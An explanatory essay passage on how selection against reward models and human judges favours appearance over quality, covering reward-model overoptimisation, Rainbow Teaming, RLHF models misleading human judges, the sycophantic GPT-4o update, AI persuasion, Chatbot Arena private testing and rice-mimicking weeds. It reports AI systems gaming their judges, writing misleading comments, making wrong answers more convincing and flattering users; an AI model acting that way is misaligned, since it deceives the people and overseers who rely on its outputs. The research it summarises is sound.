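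For example, when the proxy chose from 30,000 answers to the question about holes and water, it picked one that describes a pothole as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this long, wrong answer at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given to the short, correct answer, "A sponge".

The gap between proxy and gold may also be smaller than the gap between a real reward model and people. All the reward models in the 2022 experiment shared the GPT-3 design, and Gao and colleagues note that correlation between such models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. The experiment does not count mistakes that proxy and gold share. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the two roles, which should reduce the overlap, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work. The evidence that the curve rises and then falls is therefore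 stronger than the evidence for where it would peak if real people's preferences guided the search.

### A search that misled its reward model

Dharna and colleagues also report an unplanned case, in which an evolutionary search exploited its reward model during a project called Rainbow Teaming. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues used MAP-Elites to breed prompts that might lead a language model to give unsafe responses, so that they could find its weaknesses before anyone misused them. A prompt's fitness was a reward model's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe.

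The search found prompts that drew unsafe responses, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the reward model misclassified safe responses as unsafe. These prompts scored well, so the search kept them and bred from them, and the archive filled up with prompts that were no use to the researchers.

Samvelyan's team replaced the scores with comparisons, asking a judge to choose between two responses. He reports that this was more resilient but gives no figures. This may be because of how MAP-Elites works. With scores, a prompt mistakenly given 0.99 becomes champion, and a prompt that truly works but scores 0.95 can't replace it. With comparisons, the judge sees the harmless response beside a harmful one, and would have to repeat its mistake each time a challenger appears to keep the wrong champion in place.

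Comparisons don't help against a feature that the judge prefers even when it sees both candidates, such as the padding in the first section's example.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in ACES, a system that uses language models to write programming puzzles. A labelling model listed the skills each puzzle required, and the system tried to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began to add comments claiming that its code needed advanced skills. The labelling model copied these claims, so the archive seemed varied although much of the code was simple and irrelevant. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model. They could do this because the comments were separate from the code they wanted judged, whereas a persuasive style is harder to separate from an essay.

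### Tournaments between scientific hypotheses

Co-Scientist, a Google system, searches for scientific hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of programs built on the Gemini language model. Some propose and criticise hypotheses. Another stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks winners, and a further program uses the results to refine the ideas.

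Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do. A win raises the rating, and a win over a strong opponent raises it more. Gottweis and colleagues divided the output for 203 research goals into ten periods and found that ratings rose from the first period to the last, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses were eventually rated higher than those of several other language models.

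We'd expect ratings to rise in any search that selects for its own judge's approval. The same Gemini model writes the hypotheses and decides the debates, so a hypothesis based on one of the model's misconceptions could keep winning tournaments. As precautions, Gottweis and colleagues used a debate format, which reduced the ranking program's bias towards a particular position in the pair, and gave the critic access to web search, which helped to remove ideas that seemed novel but were implausible.

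Experts who didn't know which system had written which hypothesis then compared the output for 11 problems and gave Co-Scientist the highest average ratings for novelty and impact. The high ratings therefore didn't come only from Gemini, but the experts also judged the hypotheses by reading them, and a novel, exciting hypothesis can still be false.

Laboratory results don't depend on how much anyone likes a hypothesis. Some of the drugs the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, killed cancer cells in the laboratory at doses doctors could use. The targets it proposed for treating liver scarring showed effects in miniature livers grown from human cells. In another test, researchers asked the system how certain pieces of DNA come to be in different species of bacteria, and it proposed the same answer they had already found but not published.

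These successes involve particular hypotheses, and experts took part in all three projects. In the leukaemia project, experts also curated the system's predictions, so the successes there reflect their judgement as well as the tournament ratings. To show that higher-rated hypotheses are more likely to be true, researchers also need outcomes for low-rated ones.

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested model judgement on a larger set of known answers, using a single ranking instead of a tournament. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. GPT-5 ranked the paper's hypothesis first in 16.6% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected from random guessing. Its judgement was better than chance, but a search that relied on it would usually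 promote a wrong hypothesis.

Rajwal and colleagues got better results by measuring how predictable each hypothesis was to a language model, given the background and the question. Across seven smaller models and two ways of measuring predictability, the method picked the right hypothesis 33% of the time. The best combination reached 53%, but the researchers chose it after seeing all 14 results. They also tested the method only on fixed lists of hypotheses. An evolutionary search that used predictability as its fitness function would select for familiar wording, which a false hypothesis can have as easily as a true one.

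## Controlled studies of people judging optimised outputs

An output that fools a reward model does little harm if the people who later look at it notice the fault. The gold-and-proxy experiment couldn't test whether they would, because it used a second model in place of people. A test needs human judges who see outputs from before and after optimisation, and a record, made independently of their judgements, of which outputs are good.

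An early case showed that people can be fooled too, although a single case can't show how often this happens. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people pick the better of two short video clips of simulated robots. They trained a reward model on those choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the robots against it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. The people saw the scene from only one angle and could not judge depth, so the researchers added thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

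### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a language model's wrong outputs before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Christiano's team used on the robots. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could score the judges as well as the models.

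In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer beforehand. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues gave the judges in the reading task three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. These judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid judges more for correct verdicts and used a trial round to screen out candidates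 who were careless or agreed with everything. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For reading, Wen and colleagues trained one version against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule agreed with a student's verdicts almost as well as another student did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

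| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more often than chance.

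Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The reading judges used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of judges in the first case, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the model often argued badly for a wrong answer, for instance defending one choice but concluding with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was relevant and sounded authoritative. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students couldn't easily follow them and relied on tests. In one example, the original model's program failed the first test a student wrote, while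 the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote. But the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human opinion. Correctness improved, and judges accepted wrong outputs much less often than they did after training on the stand-in. But approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. In the reading task, the model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to argue for it, and judges tended to mark themselves as unsure. A designer who compared the models by approval could have discarded the one whose correctness had improved.

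### Faults in the training

The results depend on how Wen and colleagues trained the models, and that training had serious problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports flaws in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut each reading passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. In a check by Chandna and colleagues, GPT-4o classified about 87% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The code gave the reward models none of the passage.

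A model in this position can't learn to give correct answers, only ones that sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it as the answer to about 98% of questions, regardless of their content.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passage available to both models. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell.

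Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information deliberately, because people who rate outputs often can't check everything. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model's information, since a busy rater may well judge an argument without reading its source. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, because a developer would try to avoid doing that. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

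The dispute fits the formula for the gain from one round, in which selection can raise capability only if candidates differ in it. When a model can't see the relevant part of the passage, its answers are all about equally likely to be right, so selection can reward little except appearance. Access to the full passage created differences in capability that training could reward.

The criticism does not overturn all of the original result, because Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time might still make its remaining errors more persuasive than before, and nobody appears to have tested that with people. The programming case also had milder faults, as the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused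 the students. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the effects are as large as reported, but they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The human result is more worrying than the faulty training suggests, because the judges had the whole passage, unlike the reward model, and were still misled by arguments that training had shaped to score well with the reward model. Wen's study is good evidence that tricks learned on a poorly informed judge can work on a better informed one, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary training produces such tricks.

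*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern by counting misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a test called Marketplace, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). Ratings and misleading language rose together, but the counts don't measure whether anyone believed the language.

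### How tone affects raters

Wen's judges faced outputs that differed in many ways. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo focused on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They added a hidden instruction to the prompts of several language models, telling them to answer in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. In other runs they asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the outputs for quality, marked errors, and scored their assertiveness and complexity.

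Telling a model to be cautious changes its claims as well as its tone, which complicates the comparison. For example, the cautious instruction raised the share of outright refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so Hosking and colleagues left refusals out. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used these counts to estimate the true error rates. They acknowledge that their counts are not unbiased, because they knew what they were looking for.

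Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the tone was assertive. The crowd found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language didn't significantly change how many factual errors the crowd reported, so it doesn't seem to mislead people the way an assertive tone does.

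Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This could partly be because better answers tend to be more assertive, but an earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why tone might be able to influence the ratings. Hosking and colleagues had one group rate the overall quality of 900 outputs while another group marked specific errors. Refusals, which are easy to see, lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text, which take work to find, lowered it much less.

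When Hosking and colleagues included an answer to a different question, raters scored it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time, which shows they were paying attention. However, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, even though changing the question doesn't change whether an answer is true. People seem to form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge the details.

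Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences exploits this by making models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. The models differed in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

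Nobody can look up whether a new research idea will work, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ideas by having researchers carry them out. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts had rated proposals by people and by an AI system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which was which. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so a judge had already selected among its ideas.

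Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to 43 experienced researchers within their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. 58 expert reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives average scores out of ten.

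| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers from similar backgrounds scored the same ideas on the same scales, first as proposals and then with results, so the study directly compares how promising the ideas looked with how well they turned out. Measuring the change in each idea's score also removes the differences between strong and weak ideas, which would otherwise hide the effect in a sample of 43. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures.

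The effectiveness scores show how a judge can prefer the weaker ideas. Suppose we treat an idea's score after execution as its capability, and the amount by which its proposal scored above that as its appearance. The AI ideas were 0.66 points behind in capability but 1.83 points ahead in appearance, so they led by 1.17 points when reviewers saw only the proposals. A search that copied the better-rated proposals would have favoured the AI ideas.

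We can be fairly confident that the AI ideas lost their lead over the human ideas, but not that they ended up worse, despite the deficit of 0.66 points. When Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point, the final scores of human and AI ideas did not differ significantly on any measure.

The executors could have caused the drop by changing the AI ideas more or carrying them out less well, but Si and colleagues found little sign of this. The executors made about three changes per idea on average in both groups, and reviewers gave both groups similar scores for faithfulness to the proposal and code quality. Six AI ideas originally included evaluations by people, which the executors replaced with automatic ones, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. The executors did spend less time on AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, which might explain a little of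 the gap.

The reviewers' comments offer a better explanation. Those who read only the proposals often assumed the method would work, and one wrote that the score depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simple ones. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

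The study can't separate the tournament's effect on the inflated scores from other causes. Lucky wins in the tournament wouldn't have raised the scores, because the human reviewers judged the ideas afresh. A style that both the ranking model and the reviewers liked would have raised them, but unselected ideas from the same model might have had that style too, and Si and colleagues didn't have any of those carried out. All the ideas also concerned ways of prompting language models, so the gap might be different in a field where expert readers can predict results more accurately.

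Si and colleagues suggest testing ideas in experiments and using the results to guide their evolution. If people ran the experiments, testing one generation of 30 ideas would take about 3,000 hours. They also suggest training a model to predict the results, which would be much faster, but the search would again have a judge it could exploit.

### How far conversation can move people

Current AI systems can also change people's minds by talking to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI shifted their ratings about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did.

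Ordinary people recruited online reached 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament reached 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, although they had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching from a tool that showed them what the AI would have said didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

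Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Being persuaded about a policy is different from misjudging a piece of work. People who change their minds may have heard good arguments, and the experiment has no correct answer, so the change can't be counted as an error. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, whereas the candidates in a search may simply be displayed on a screen. And the participants were giving their own opinions rather than inspecting something testable.

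The study is relevant to searches in which candidates can try to persuade the judge. In Harris's model of self-designing programs, for example, humans may talk to a program before deciding how much computing power it gets. The results suggest that even a human skilled in argument would be at a disadvantage in such a conversation. Knowledge of the subject may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

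### From these studies to evolutionary search

None of these studies ran an evolutionary search with people as judges. Christiano's robot and Wen's models used reinforcement learning. The AI ideas in Si's study went through a tournament but weren't used to produce new ideas, and Hosking's team changed the tone by hand. Like evolutionary search, the robot's training, the training of Wen's models and the tournament all involved optimisation against a judge. Such optimisation favours anything that raises the score, whichever method produces the candidates.

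Evolutionary search could easily find some of the same features. Hosking and colleagues made answers more assertive by adding one sentence to the prompt. In a search that evolves prompts, as Rainbow Teaming did, a single mutation could add such a sentence, and it would spread if raters scored the results.

Wen and colleagues used 8,525 questions for reinforcement learning in the reading task, and an automatic reward scored every attempt. A person who judges every candidate sees a few hundred at most, which limits the search. Misleading features are therefore more likely to arise when a model does the scoring and people check only the final results, as Wen's judges did.

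A modest difference in how often people accept wrong outputs compounds over generations. Suppose a search starts with equal numbers of two kinds of wrong program, and only accepted programs leave copies. Judges accept one kind 29.6% of the time and the other 47.9%, the rates in Wen's programming task. Each program of the second kind then leaves, on average, 1.6 times as many copies per round, so after five rounds the second kind outnumbers the first by about 11 to 1.

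A correct program could replace both wrong programs only if judges recognised it as correct. If they accepted it only 40% of the time, the better-disguised wrong program would replace it.

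## Observations from farming and from deployed AI systems

Researchers designed most of the studies described so far to learn about selection or to improve a search. Farmers and AI companies select for practical reasons, so their choices can show whether people favour appearance when nobody is testing for it. These cases have no control groups, which makes the causes harder to establish.

Selection is evolution in the strict sense only if the selected candidates leave varied descendants that face selection in turn. The table shows how this test applies to a rice-field weed, an update to ChatGPT, a public contest between AI models, and a comparison of AI and human office work.

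| Case | What varied | What was copied | Who selected | Independent measure of quality | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnyard grass | Inherited shape and colour | Plants that escaped weeding, through their seeds | Farmers | The rice harvest | Yes, for centuries |
| GPT-4o update | Changes to the model's training | The version sent to all users | Users, then OpenAI | None for flattery | During training, but only one at release |
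| Chatbot Arena | Private versions of a model | The version a company released | Voters, then the company | None in the votes | Usually one per release |
| GDPval | Work by different AI models | Nothing | Professionals, as graders | None apart from the graders' opinions | None |

### Weeds that came to look like rice

In Vavilovian mimicry, a weed evolves to resemble a crop because people pull out the plants that look different. It is named after the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who proposed that the ancestors of oats and rye were weeds that came to resemble wheat because this saved them from weeding (Williams, 2020, *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*).

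The best-documented example is barnyard grass in Asian rice fields. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the common form as a sprawling plant with red stems, and the mimic as an upright plant with green stems, like rice. Farmers traditionally weeded by hand and removed whatever stood out. A plant that looked slightly more like rice was more likely to survive and set seed, and its offspring inherited the resemblance.

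Weeds can evolve to resemble rice even if the resemblance only occasionally fools farmers. Suppose farmers weed a field once a season, removing half of the ordinary weeds and 40% of the look-alikes. The look-alikes then survive at 1.2 times the rate of the ordinary weeds. If they start at one for every thousand ordinary weeds, they catch up after 38 seasons, assuming that offspring resemble their parents and all seeds sprout the next year. If farmers weed three times a season with the same accuracy, the look-alikes survive at 1.73 times the rate and catch up in 13 seasons. Weeding more often leaves fewer weeds, but the survivors come to resemble rice sooner.

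Farmers wanted plants that produce rice, but judged them by whether they looked like rice. Barnyard grass came to resemble the crop without any intent to do so, but it never produces rice, so only its appearance improved by the farmers' standard.

### The genetic evidence

To study the resemblance, the researchers had to rule out differences caused by soil or water. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, they report growing more than 800 samples of barnyard grass from across China in one experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each. They repeated the work with about 250 samples in 2018. Consistent differences between plants grown side by side are likely to be inherited.

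Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, compared the genomes of mimetic and non-mimetic plants from the Yangtze River basin. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) reports that they divided 328 samples into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups. Plants from dry farmland tended to have loose leaves, crooked stem joints and red or purple stem bases. Those from paddies had compact leaves, straight joints, green bases, and side shoots (tillers) that grew at a small angle to the main stem. They resembled rice most closely as seedlings.

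The mimetic plants had less genetic diversity than the others, and their ancestors had passed through a bottleneck, a period when only a small population left descendants. A bottleneck alone could have happened by chance, for example if a few seeds founded a new population, but Ye and colleagues also found signs of selection in particular stretches of the genome containing 87 genes that probably affect plant shape. One of these, LAZY1, is a key gene for tiller angle.

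Ye and colleagues estimate that the mimetic plants split from the others as recently as 1,000 years ago. This was around the time of China's Song dynasty, when the population was growing rapidly and rice was becoming more important. According to Washington University in St. Louis, farmers in the Yangtze basin had begun to grow a fast-maturing rice from Southeast Asia that allowed two harvests a year, and may have weeded more intensively as a result.

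The genomes show selection for upright growth, but not that farmers caused it. Upright plants might also compete better for light in a dense stand of rice. Green stems are harder to explain this way, and the timing fits hand weeding, so farmers are the most likely cause. Some further support comes from the United States, where common barnyard grass is a major weed but the mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand.

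Weeds can also come to look like a crop by breeding with it. *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms* traces some traits of Japanese weedy rice, a close relative of the crop, to crosses with cultivated rice. These crosses made some strains shorter and so harder to tell from the crop. Unexpectedly, they also passed on seed dormancy, which helps weeds persist.

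Farmers who use herbicides no longer depend on telling weeds from rice, because a herbicide works on a plant's chemistry. Weeds therefore stopped benefiting from looking like rice and began to benefit from resisting herbicides. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which covers 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 countries, reports several mutations that protect the weeds by altering the molecules that herbicides attack.

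*Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* lists as open questions whether barnyard grass is losing its resemblance to rice where herbicides have replaced hand weeding, and whether mimicry has a disadvantage for the plant. If looking like rice uses resources that a plant could otherwise put into seeds, the resemblance should fade once farmers stop selecting for it. The resemblance could persist for a long time if mimicry has no disadvantage.

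### The GPT-4o update

AI developers also choose which versions of their models to keep, partly based on users' opinions. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

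OpenAI's developers usually test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones into a candidate model. They first train the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The developers decide how much weight each signal gets.

OpenAI's April candidate combined changes to the use of customer feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that the memory feature, which lets the model use information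 from past conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal, but 5 points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer loses by 0.6 points if user ratings make up 30% of the total, but wins by 0.2 if they make up 40%. Because reinforcement learning adjusts the model many times, even this small advantage can make flattery much more common.

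### What the reviews missed

OpenAI then ran its standard tests of the candidate's abilities and behaviour, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one. OpenAI compares such groups by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

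Expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, were less satisfied. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh the positive numbers against the testers' vague doubts, and it released the model.

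The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions. A thumbs-up, for example, can record that someone enjoyed an answer but not whether they later regretted acting on it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

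OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Users' opinions were part of the evidence that led to the withdrawal, so human judgement contributed to the correction as well as the mistake, but the later judgements came from far more users.

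OpenAI now says that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers, but one case is not enough to show that they are better judges than ordinary users. OpenAI also examined this case because the testers' doubts had proved right. To know how reliable such doubts are, we would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI gives no figures for this, or for how strongly users in the A/B test preferred the new model.

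The choice between the old and new versions was a single round of selection. A series of such updates could come closer to evolution, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. OpenAI says that training for an update starts from a base model that has not yet learned from ratings, so a new version may inherit its predecessor's training methods but not its weights. If OpenAI kept the methods that produced popular models and varied them for the next update, and users liked flattery, changes that made the models more flattering could accumulate in those methods.

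### Private contests on Chatbot Arena

The test of GPT-4o compared a new version with the old one, but some companies have tested many versions of a model against one another on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. On the chess rating scale, which the Arena's scores resemble, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

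In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 2 million contests and found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model, then published only the score of the one they preferred. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

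A company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from luck as well as quality, as with the best-of-n selection described earlier. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model after internal tests suggested they were about equally good. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

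The 17-point difference between the identical copies is well within the margin of error of about 21 points either way for each score. But such errors can still give a real advantage to a company with many entries. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had this margin of error (taken as a 95% interval), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about 2.2 times its standard error.

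### How large is the advantage?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary reports about 100 points from testing only 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions and the second about 65. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Meta gained.

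In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the website, objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to about 52%. It says this gain disappears as new votes arrive, and that any company may test several versions if the website has capacity. It also promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

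The two sides partly measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticising the simulation, separates random error in the scores from real differences between versions. LMArena's 11 points include only random error, since its simulation used identical models. The figures from Singh and colleagues also include real differences in how much voters like each version. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that these differences are not a problem, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

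New votes address the complaint about luck because they average out judge noise, but they don't settle what makes a version "best". The effect of appearance remains, so a version that wins votes with a confident or friendly style will keep winning them. To find out how much of a winning version's lead came from style, someone would have to test it and the rejected versions on questions with known answers. Outsiders can't do this while the rejected versions remain private.

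Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that models can improve at winning this kind of contest without improving much elsewhere. They trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions designed to resemble those on Arena. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

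LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's own rankings. That makes the test more relevant, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

Choosing one of 27 versions for release is a single round of selection. The process would become evolution if the company built its next 27 versions by varying the winner. Training on the votes would also let the effect accumulate. Singh and colleagues show that companies with many entries collect more data from the website, but not how the companies use that data.

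### Formatting and accuracy in professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing slides and spreadsheets. Experts from the relevant occupation compared AI work with a human professional's without being told which was which, though the style of the AI work sometimes revealed it. They spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena may spend only moments on a vote.

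Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, and the experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude excelled at visual presentation, such as document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 excelled at accuracy, including calculating correctly and following instructions carefully. A company that copied whichever model the experts preferred would have chosen Claude, even though GPT-5 was more accurate.

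Experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly for formatting errors and Claude's most often for not following the instructions fully, which fits the same contrast. Claude also led on every type of file except plain text, where layout matters least and GPT-5 came first. But different occupations use different types of file, so the tasks themselves could explain some of that difference.

Patwardhan and colleagues then tried to fix GPT-5's formatting with a longer prompt. They told the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, and to check that it had followed the instructions. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. We can't attribute all of this gain to formatting, since they also told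 the model to check that its work was correct.

Formatting can make a report more useful. If black squares cover the text, for example, removing them lets the client read it. Better design counts as mere appearance here only when it raises the experts' opinion by more than it helps the client. GDPval can't be used to measure how often this happens, because its graders give one overall preference and nobody tracks what happens when the work is used.

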